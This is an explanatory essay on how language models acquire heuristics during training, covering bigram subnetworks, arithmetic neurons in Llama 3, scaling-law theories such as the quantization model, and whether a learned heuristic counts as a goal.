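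The frequent pairing of "dog" and "barks" helps a model learn verb agreement because it points to the position that the agreement rule needs, whereas counting symbols draws the first layer toward the wrong position. Similarly, in Bardone and colleagues' artificial data, the simple pattern helped with the complex one only when the two were related.

Two heuristics can also compete within a network. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention from the start, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, before the usual steep fall. These models seemed to use words from anywhere in the text, largely regardless of distance. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at step 100,000 than ordinary training did, and syntactic attention then appeared sooner and more strongly. By step 300,000 the advantage was gone. The team also chose 3,000 steps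 because, of the several durations they tried, it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so even the early advantage may be partly luck.

Longer suppression harmed the models. Once they had learned the alternative strategy, syntactic attention never rose abruptly as it usually does, even after the team lifted the penalty. The models did worst when the penalty ended while the alternative was still emerging.

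Chen and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, in which an overly simple strategy keeps the model from learning a better one. They count syntactic attention as simple partly because people can interpret it. But the alternative strategy resembles Choshen and colleagues' bag-of-words predictor, and ignoring word order is arguably simpler than tracking grammar. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a strategy learned early can block another than that simple strategies block complex ones.

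### Unlearning a simple rule

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how learners get past a rule that is mostly right. They showed 207 people pictures of bugs with three features, such as wing shape, and asked them to sort the bugs into good and bad. Sorting by one feature alone was correct for six of the eight kinds of bug. The team also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of 240 examples.

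At first, both people and networks got the exceptions right less than half the time, because they applied the rule to them. The order of the examples then affected how many learned the exceptions as well as the rule, even though the total number of each kind was the same:

| Order of examples | People who learned both | Networks that learned both |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, with more and more exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% |
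| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The rule was not a necessary step for people, since some learned the exceptions without visibly following the rule first. With mixed examples, 30.4% of those who followed only the rule in one training block had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the next, compared with 11.5% of those who had been doing something else. The higher rate among rule-followers suggests that the rule helped, but people who found it may simply have been paying more attention.

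The networks' behavior may explain why the exceptions are hard to learn afterwards. As a network learns the rule, the features that the rule ignores fade from its internal representation. Errors on the exceptions then produce only weak gradients for restoring those features, much as a weight gets a very small gradient when the part of the network that uses it is still near zero. Networks that ended training with a richer internal representation classified the exceptions more accurately.

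A second experiment, with 1,027 people, varied what learners knew beforehand. Some first practised on different bugs with a rule about one feature, while others practised with a rule that combined two. Among people who then saw mixed examples, 41.7% of the one-feature group were using both the rule and the exceptions in the last block, compared with 51.4% of the two-feature group. When the exceptions came in gradually, 78.8% of the one-feature group and 73.4% of the two-feature group were using both. Practice with a one-feature rule therefore seemed to hinder learning when the examples were mixed, but not when the exceptions came in gradually. In networks, too, the gradual order helped more after one-feature practice. That difference disappeared when the hidden layer was kept fixed, which supports the explanation based on faded features.

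Whether the benefit comes from learning the rule *first* is less clear. In the rule-first order, exceptions made up half of the last block, so learners saw many of them just before the test. The team checked whether this mattered in the networks by adding a final block with the same mixture for all of them. The rule-first order still improved accuracy on the exceptions, but by 4.0 percentage points instead of 6.3, and seeing the exceptions first no longer did any harm. Part of the effect in the networks therefore came from what they had seen most recently.

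These networks had three inputs and 32 hidden units. The team added noise to them partly because earlier work predicted that the order of examples would matter more under noise. Rubruck and colleagues acknowledge that such ordering does not reliably help deep networks. Chen and colleagues expect that showing large language models simple text early in training would encourage simple strategies that improve early performance but harm it later.

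## Do simple heuristics survive in capable models?

Some simple heuristics survive in capable models, but later learning changes their role. Early in training, a model's predictions stop resembling those of a word-pair predictor, yet researchers can still extract such a predictor from the finished network, and removing the predictor's weights badly damages the model. Models with up to 70 billion weights seem to do arithmetic by using many small rules at once. Other networks learn something close to a general algorithm, sometimes with a heuristic built into it.

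We can't tell from a network's predictions alone whether later learning replaced an early rule or added to it. In the text "the A the B the C the D …", a network could learn to predict B after "A the" in two ways. It could compute the probability directly from both words, or keep the word-pair rule, which gives each noun a probability of 1/4 after "the", and add a large score to B whenever A came before. Both methods would produce the same output with different weights.

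### Word pairs inside trained models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a word-pair predictor inside finished GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion weights. They froze the weights and trained a mask, which has one adjustable number per weight and gradually settles on either keeping that weight or setting it to zero. Training the mask minimised

loss = cross-entropy between bigram probabilities and the masked model's predictions + λ × share of weights kept

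A larger λ leaves fewer weights. The mask did not cover the embeddings, which represent the tokens at the input and output.

In every model, the search found a set of weights that behaved much like a bigram predictor, which uses only the latest token to predict the next. In Pythia 1B, about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those covered by the mask, were enough for the losses on individual tokens to correlate at 0.959 with the bigram predictor's. The correlation for the whole model was only 0.632. Allowing more than about 10 million weights brought little improvement in any model, so the bigram weights take up a smaller share of a larger network. These weights were concentrated in the first feed-forward layer. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, which is enough for bigram prediction.

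The hidden predictor also outlasted the word-pair stage in the model's output. It was at its best more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions were closest to word pairs. From about step 4,000 it became harder to extract from Pythia 1B, and the correlation that 500,000 weights could reach fell from 0.949 to 0.919 by the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses these weights for more subtle predictions.

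They then removed only the word-pair weights from the full models. This raised the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set that a second mask had selected to reproduce the full model's predictions. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. Without the word-pair weights, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. This suggests that later layers rely on what these weights compute, because if the word-pair rule were just one contribution among many, removing it should mainly have harmed predictions that depend on the previous word.

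It is less certain that the intact model makes a word-pair prediction as a separate step, and Chang and Bergen do not claim that it does. Searching for a mask is a form of training, so it can create a predictor that was not there before. When they replaced all of Pythia 1B's weights except the embeddings with random numbers, a search with no limit on the number of weights still reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. Much of the word-pair information must therefore be in the embeddings. The damage from removing the weights that the mask selects is better evidence that the trained model uses them, though it doesn't show exactly what they compute when the rest of the network is present.

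### Rules that match the output

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared models with a much richer set of counting rules. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed that exact phrase in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model gave the highest probability to the same token.

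The main test used a model with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The table shows how often the top guesses agreed on new stories.

| Rules available | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest run of up to seven tokens found in the training text | 56.7% |
| Best rule for each prediction, using runs of the latest tokens | 65.6% |
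| The same, but rules may drop tokens | 71.1% |
| The same, but rules may also use wildcards | 78.0% |

With a different measure of closeness, the agreement was 79%. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia it was 68%.

These figures measure how often a rule matches the model's prediction, not how the model makes it, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction. Similarly, an observer who can pick either "always yes" or "always no" after hearing each answer to a series of yes-or-no questions will match every answer without learning how the person decides. The rise from 56.7% to 78.0% in the table comes entirely from adding rules and choosing among them. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the model; an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule fits.

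The match is still informative, because predictions that stayed nearly the same across five training runs tended to be close to some rule, even in contexts that were rare in the training text. Nguyen also found that the model's predictions eventually moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context while still moving toward those with six or seven. Nguyen describes this as complex rules supplanting easier ones, which is accurate for the output. But Chang and Bergen's results suggest that the model can keep using the weights behind a simple rule after its output stops following that rule.

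### Arithmetic from many small rules

Word pairs are close to the task models are trained on. Arithmetic is a harder test, because a short general method exists and a model could in principle have learned it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models, including the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers did not train the models further on arithmetic.

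The team looked for the parts involved by replacing each part's output, one at a time, with its output on a different prompt and measuring how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of these layers, or roughly 200, were enough for most of the model's performance.

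A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer. Its activation, a single number, controls how strongly it raises or lowers the logits of certain tokens. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it raises the logits of the correct answer, 158, and of 30 wrong ones.

Combining several such neurons can single out the answer. Suppose two invented neurons join the real one, and each of the three adds 5 to the logits of the numbers it favours:

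- The real neuron favours 150 to 180.
- An invented neuron favours 120 to 165.
- Another favours numbers ending in 8, because 6 − 8 leaves a last digit of 8.

Only 158 gets all three boosts, for a total of 15. Twenty other numbers get 10, and the rest get 5 or nothing. If all numbers from 0 to 999 start with equal scores, softmax gives 158 a probability of about 88%. Without the last-digit neuron, 158 ties with 15 other numbers and its probability drops to about 6%. In the real model, each neuron contributes only a little and many overlap, so losing one matters much less.

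Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons by type of rule, such as "the result is in this range" or "the first number is even". Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

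Pythia 6.9B seems to have improved at arithmetic by adding and strengthening these rules rather than by replacing them with a general procedure. At step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, many of the final neurons already followed the same rules, and more gradually began to do so. At every checkpoint the team examined, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

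The conclusion has limits. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and other people might have divided them differently. The models also treated numbers such as 226 as single tokens, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in schools hard to use. The team notes that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

### When the correct answer is improbable text

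Pretraining has a different influence on tasks whose answer should not depend on probability. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on 11 tasks, such as reversing a list of words and decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 reversed lists correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but 53% when it was an improbable one. For the cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

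Models also did better on more common tasks. GPT-4 did better on ciphers with a shift of 13, which are over 100 times as common on the internet as those with a shift of 12. The team claims only that models do worse on the rarer tasks under the same conditions, not that they can't do them.

A predictor whose decoding is uncertain would be expected to prefer probable answers. Suppose the letters favour an unusual sentence over an ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text. Multiplying the two ratios favours the ordinary sentence by 10 to 1. A predictor that decoded every letter with certainty would not need to take into account how common each sentence was. The preference is therefore a sign of uncertain decoding combined with good estimates of which sentences are likely. It differs from the leftover bias toward common words in Michaelov and colleagues'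 regressions, since the probability of a whole sentence also depends on its grammar and meaning.

Training for reasoning weakened the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Differences in performance between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but returned in harder versions of the tasks. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

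High accuracy can also hide the effect. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Models from 2025 and 2026 are much stronger than any that McCoy and colleagues tested, so the old scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail. Testing whether the preference persists would require harder tasks or a count of reasoning tokens.

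Another option is to ask a question that has no correct answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tests the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models this way by asking for the shift behind strings of random letters. No shift turns these strings into English, so the letters give no reason to prefer one shift over another. If a model consistently answered 13, that preference would have to come from the model, regardless of how well it could decode.

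### A general method and a shortcut

Networks can also learn general methods. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on how small networks perform integer addition and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that some small, specialised networks learn mathematical algorithms for modular addition, but consider it unclear whether this applies to general-purpose models.

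In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task closer to following a story or a computer program. A model receives a series of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and must give their order after each instruction. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, most already pretrained on text, on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods, neither of which worked through the sequence one step at a time.

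The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. This works because rearrangements can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

The parity-associative algorithm starts with a shortcut, which is to compute parity. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Turning ABC into BAC takes one swap, so its parity is odd, while turning ABC into BCA takes two, so its parity is even. Parity is easy to compute because the model only has to determine whether the sequence contains an even or odd number of odd rearrangements. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. The model then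 finds the right order among those left by combining groups of steps.

Parity never rules out the correct order, so it is more reliable than the heuristics for text. The weakness is in the second stage, which seems hard for the networks to learn robustly. Models that used parity still got it right on sequences too long for them to get the order right. Models that used the associative algorithm generally handled longer sequences and learned faster, but their accuracy still dropped steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to that of the training sequences.

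A network's early learning determined which method it ended up with. Models that ended up using parity learned to predict it across the whole sequence before they learned the order, while the others learned both together. Pythia models tended toward the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and toward parity if they weren't, and GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which method a model learned.

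The team could also steer a model toward the parity method by training it to predict parity before the main task, even if it was a pretrained Pythia model that would normally have learned the other method. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li says that models that use a heuristic early in training start to build it into their mechanisms. This is the clearest case of an early shortcut surviving as part of a more capable method, but it comes from small models and artificial sequences. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations described in ordinary text.

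### Many heuristics or one algorithm?

It can be hard to distinguish an algorithm, which applies the same procedure to every input, from a collection of heuristics, which applies different rules to different inputs. Suppose a network that adds numbers had reliable neurons for every range of ten and every last digit, and each neuron boosted the answers that fit it by the same amount. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one with a given last digit, so only the correct answer would get both boosts, and the network would always be right. It would be fair to call that an algorithm, although each neuron on its own would look like a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues discuss a similar overlap. Earlier researchers had found that language models use repeating, wave-like features to add numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as part of a larger set of rules.

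Correct answers on familiar problems don't show which description is better, because both predict them. Counting neurons helps rule out plain memorisation. About 500,000 additions of two whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000, and the team needed only about 3,200 neurons in the later layers to account for most of the performance on them. But that count is compatible with both a set of a few thousand rules and an algorithm with redundant parts.

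Removing parts of a network is a better test. If the network uses one procedure for every problem, damaging a central step should affect nearly all problems, whereas damaging one heuristic should mainly affect the problems it applies to. The arithmetic results fit the second pattern. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four operations were also unique to that operation.

Another test is to make the problems larger. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,800, so a collection of such rules has to grow with the range of numbers, while an algorithm can reuse the same steps. But failure on larger problems doesn't prove that a network lacks an algorithm, since the networks with the associative algorithm also failed on sequences that were too long.

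The most demanding test of a claim about a network's internals is to predict the network's errors before seeing them. Barez and colleagues report a growing view that such claims should be falsifiable and reproducible. The account of the parity method passed one such test when Li and colleagues gave a model an altered sequence and then restored only part of the original computation. The model's wrong answers had the wrong parity, as the account predicted. Li and colleagues still regard such results as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm.

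The arithmetic account has not passed an equally clear test. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, so a lack of rules does not by itself explain the errors. The neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was only slightly larger on the problems the model solved. A forecast based on that boost would therefore probably misclassify many problems, even though removing the neurons shows that the model depends on them.

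## How do small gains in prediction add up to capability?

Small gains add up because predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, each of which hardly affects the average loss but matters a lot where it applies. Suppose a skill helps with one word in 10,000 and saves 2 bits there. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 bits per word. In Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper text, knowing the previous word saved about 2.5 bits per word, which is over 12,000 times as much. But on a test made up only of questions that need the skill, the gain is the full 2 bits, enough to raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, even though the average loss has barely changed.

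A thousand such skills, each needed in different places, would together lower the average loss by 0.2 bits. Even a rare skill is worth learning if the text is long enough. On the compression account, if a skill takes a million bits to describe and saves 0.0002 bits per word, the savings equal the length of the description after 5 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 3,000 times as many tokens.

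This arithmetic doesn't explain why the loss falls as regularly as it does when developers build larger models.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size or from the amount of text in its training. The usual form is a power law:

loss = E + A × N^(−α)

N is the number of weights, E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the part of the loss above E by the same factor, 10^(−α). A similar formula describes the effect of more data.

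In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a scaling exponent α of about 0.083 for six Pythia models, close to the 0.076 that earlier researchers measured on other models. At that rate, increasing the number of weights tenfold removes about 17% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many weights. The team left a seventh, larger model out of the estimate because it did not fit the curve.

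Exponents like this depend on how researchers fit the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) warns that leaving out E can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

### A ranked list of skills

Michaud and colleagues explain the power law by supposing that prediction depends on a long list of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One quantum might recall a fact and another might carry out an algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of words that call for the k-th quantum falls as a power of its rank:

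p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks k, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. This distribution is Zipf's law applied to skills instead of words, with a slightly steeper decline.

For the simplest derivation, assume that every word depends on exactly one skill. The loss on that word is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every skill. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

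L(n) = a × (share of words that need skills 1 to n) + b × (share that need later skills)

Since the two shares add up to 1, this equals

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (share that need later skills)

To find that last share, the derivation replaces the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks above n with the area under the curve x^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity. The area is n^(−α)/α, so

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

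The avoidable loss therefore falls as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size N, so the loss follows the same power law in N.

With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, the most common skill would help with about 8% of words, and a skill needed at one word in 10,000 would rank about 475th. A network that had learned the 475 or so most common skills would still have about 57% of the avoidable loss left to remove, and one that had learned the first million would have about 30% left. In this model, most of the possible improvement comes from skills that each barely change the average loss.

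The amount of data matters because a network needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A text of D words contains about D × p(k) examples of skill k, so the last skill the network can learn is skill n, where D × p(n) = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The data exponent should therefore always be a little smaller than the size exponent. For Pythia, the data exponent would be about 0.077.

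Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill saves the same number of bits, but they still got exact or approximate power laws when they tried other assumptions. Their assumption about the order of learning is more questionable. They rank skills by frequency, although on the compression account a skill's complexity should matter too. They also treat skills as independent, but Chang and colleagues' loss curves suggest that models can learn some things only after others. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others might be more realistic.

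### Evidence for separate skills

To test whether the mechanism could work at all, the team built a task that satisfied its assumptions. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker showing which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, so a subtask can't be partly solved. The frequency of the subtasks fell with rank to the power −1.4, so the last was about 6,000 times as rare as the first and appeared about once in each batch of 20,000 examples.

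The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, with the drops coming roughly in order of subtask frequency. The average loss across subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. Networks also solved more subtasks when they were larger or trained on more data. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, perhaps because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned.

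The results for language are less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million tokens and followed individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. Loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. Borrowing terms from genetics, where some traits depend on one gene and others on many, they suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. But we would also expect gradual improvement if models learned no discrete skills, so this explanation makes the hypothesis fit the most common pattern without providing evidence for it. The abrupt drops aren't decisive either, because the team had only one model of each size and some of the drops could be noise.

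The team then tried to count the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly with a probability above 90%, and computed the gradient of the loss on each. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have gradients that affect the same weights. Many groups made sense to a human reader. In one, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers, though the numbers differed between examples.

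If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should be proportional to their rank raised to the power −1.08. The team measured an exponent of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This is a weak test, because even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows a size exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. The method also assumes that each token depends on only one quantum, which the team considers unrealistic. A sample of 10,000 tokens is too small to reveal a skill needed to predict only one token in 10,000.

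### Longer contexts instead of separate skills

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect of more data without supposing discrete skills. In its theory, a model trained on more text can use words further back. This extends the pattern in which models match short sequences of words before longer ones, but the theory compares separate models trained on different amounts of data instead of following one model through training.

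The derivation starts from two properties of a text. The first is how much a longer context helps. If H(n) is the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees the previous n tokens, then the loss it could still avoid with unlimited context is roughly

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

The second is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart with how often it would occur by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table falls roughly as n^(−β).

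A model can learn to use tokens at distance n only if the data shows that they matter. In a text of P tokens, chance alone produces patterns with a strength of about 1/√P. The furthest usable distance n* is therefore where the real pattern sinks to that level:

(n*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Putting n* into the first formula gives the avoidable loss:

L(P) − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured both exponents on TinyStories and on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns follow from them.

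| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Data needed to double the usable distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 3.4 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 3.7 times as much |

Cagnetta and colleagues report that these predictions closely match the loss of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models they trained from scratch, especially models with long contexts. When they rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths using only γ and β, the curves nearly coincided. This is a stricter test than matching one slope, because many theories could produce the right slope.

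The prediction depends somewhat on neural networks. Nobody can count the continuations of every long context, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Three kinds of Transformer gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns nearly everything within its usable distance. The team expects this assumption to fail for n-gram predictors and shallow networks, so the statistics of the text set the exponent only if the learner is good enough. The theory covers the effect of data when model size is not a limit, and doesn't predict the effect of adding weights.

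### A scaling law without a power law in the data

Both explanations trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law in the loss even when the data had none. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points in which any two points had the same chance of being linked, and each point had roughly 13 neighbours. They then trained small Transformers to predict the next point in a walk that moves to a random neighbour at every step. Such a walk is equivalent to a bigram text in which all words are about equally common and the connection between distant words fades exponentially instead of as a power law.

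The loss still followed power laws, with an exponent of about 1.03 for the number of weights and 0.75 for the amount of data. Exponential curves, the natural alternative, fitted much worse.

The quantization model can't easily account for this. If all M skills were equally common, the share of words that need unlearned skills would be 1 − n/M, and the loss would fall in a straight line until the network had learned everything. Sampling error is an older and simpler reason for a power law, and it does apply to this data. A table of counts estimates each probability with some error, and the extra loss from that error is proportional to 1/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1 whatever the frequencies of the words. The Transformers' exponent of 0.75 means they improved less with each tenfold increase in data than a table of counts would, and sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference.

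The experiment shows that a power law in the data isn't necessary for a scaling law. A power law in the data could still cause the scaling law for language, which has far richer structure than a random walk. To study cases between the two, Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on web text, on text generated by small language models, and on text generated from word pairs. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the unpredictability of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

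That 0.5 and Cagnetta and colleagues' 0.14 to 0.19 measure different things, so they need not conflict. Barkeshli and colleagues fixed the model's size and subtracted the loss at which a model of that size would level off, while Cagnetta and colleagues studied models large enough that size didn't matter. A smooth power law is therefore poor evidence for any particular theory of what models learn, and the observations on individual tokens and context lengths are stronger evidence.

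### A bag of heuristics

A post on the forum LessWrong, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, generalizes the idea of accumulating skills into a hypothesis about neural networks. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from data, such as a lookup or a logical rule. For example, one heuristic might add to the evidence for "dog" when dog-like ears and a dog-like snout appear together. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their results.

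The post claims that a collection of heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes, including any search or planning. It also claims, less confidently, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach general intelligence and beyond. In the quantization model's terms, a new quantum would be a new heuristic or a new connection between two existing ones.

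Small additions could become powerful in combination. A thousand heuristics form nearly 500,000 pairs, so even if only a small fraction of the pairs are useful, a network could handle many situations that never occurred in training. The neurons that jointly do arithmetic in Llama 3 are a modest example. The post also cites a network trained on the board game Othello, which seems to work out the legal moves using many small rules.

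The author acknowledges that the hypothesis's main weakness is that it is consistent with every possible behaviour of future systems, because any computation breaks down into simple functions if the bag of heuristics is large enough. The author answers that the hypothesis also implies that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they work together, which can be tested. Readers replied that this doesn't follow, because a computer built from millions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy to understand. One suggested adding limits that an experiment could check, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five others. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to such limits.

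In another exchange, a reader pointed out that language models decode a one-letter shift cipher better than memorised cases would explain, since that cipher is simple but not especially common. The author answered that a network could have one heuristic for turning each letter into the next and others for chaining them together. Both may be right, but then "a bag of heuristics" includes what most people would call an algorithm, and the phrase is no longer much use for predicting how a model will generalise.

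The evidence so far also comes from a biased sample. As the author notes, researchers can find simple heuristics inside a network more easily than complicated structures, so heuristics would turn up more often even if they accounted for only part of its performance. The argument for the second claim also has a gap. If larger models have more heuristics and are also more capable, that shows only that nobody has yet found a limit to what heuristics can do, not that no limit exists.

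### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. Raising that probability from 80% to 95% then raises the chance of credit from about 11% to about 60%.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
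|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 11% |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 35% |
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 90% |

The loss falls by 0.68 bits between the first and second rows, while the test score rises by 11 points. The loss then falls by another 0.25 bits between the second and fourth rows, while the score rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly at the end, though the model had been improving all along. Michaud and colleagues mention earlier research that explains many reported sudden gains in ability this way.

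All-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the loss itself sometimes drops abruptly. It did so on each of the 500 parity subtasks and on many single tokens in Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models. Those drops happened during training, however, and whether an ability appears suddenly between one model size and the next is a separate question.

In the quantization model, networks learn skills in ranked order, so a task that draws on skills scattered along the ranking improves gradually, while one that depends on a single skill, or on several with nearly the same rank, improves all at once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Researchers would first have to recognise where in the text the ability helps, which is difficult for a skill that no existing model has. Michaelov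 and colleagues found that models improved on standard tests after passing through the n-gram stage. This loosely fits the quantization model, since the tests depend on knowledge that few words in ordinary text require.

### Training after pretraining

These theories all concern the loss on a given body of text, and that loss does not determine what a model of 2026 can do. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, so the target is no longer to predict what a person would have written next.

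A step of reasoning that helps with one word in 10,000 on the web may be necessary in every problem of a mathematics course, so reinforcement learning on such problems rewards it constantly. Developers can also make such a skill more useful during pretraining by choosing text that requires it more often. If they raised the share of words that need the skill from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it would move from about 475th to about seventh in the ranking for Pythia. The resulting model could be much better at mathematics without improving at predicting ordinary web pages.

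Training for reasoning seems to weaken some habits of a text predictor, as in McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1-preview. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or makes better use of old ones. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* offers the guess that training on human feedback needs relatively few examples because it mostly changes how existing heuristics combine. A footnote raises the opposite possibility, that a pretrained model is so good at learning that it picks up new heuristics easily. Researchers could compare the two by giving the pretrained model a very large number of attempts at each problem. If later training only recombines existing heuristics, at least a few of those attempts should succeed on most of the problems that the finished model solves. If it adds new skills, every attempt should fail on some of those problems.

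## Is a learned heuristic a goal?

A heuristic is not a goal just because training kept it for lowering the loss. Researchers disagree about what else must be true of the system that uses it, and about whether training tends to make that true. The simplest case is a model that has learned only word frequencies.

### Three descriptions of a word-frequency model

The word-frequency predictor for the text "the A the B the C the D …" gives "the" a probability of 1/2 and each noun 1/8, whatever came before. An observer could describe it in three ways:

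- It wants to say "the".
- It wants low loss.
- It has a disposition to give "the" half the probability, and training selected that disposition because it lowers the loss.

All three seem to fit what the model does in training. The first two are also tempting because "in order to" has two meanings. It can describe a purpose someone has in mind, as when a person opens an umbrella in order to stay dry. It can also only explain why a trait survived, as when we say that a duck has oily feathers in order to stay dry. "The model predicts 'the' in order to lower its loss" is true in the second sense, but readers can easily take it in the first.

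The first description correctly suggests that the model will predict "the" where it doesn't belong, such as after another "the". But something that wanted to say "the" would give it as much probability as possible, whereas this model gives it 1/2. If the model gave it 99%, training would lower that probability again. How often "the" appears in the output also depends on the decoding method, which is not part of the network.

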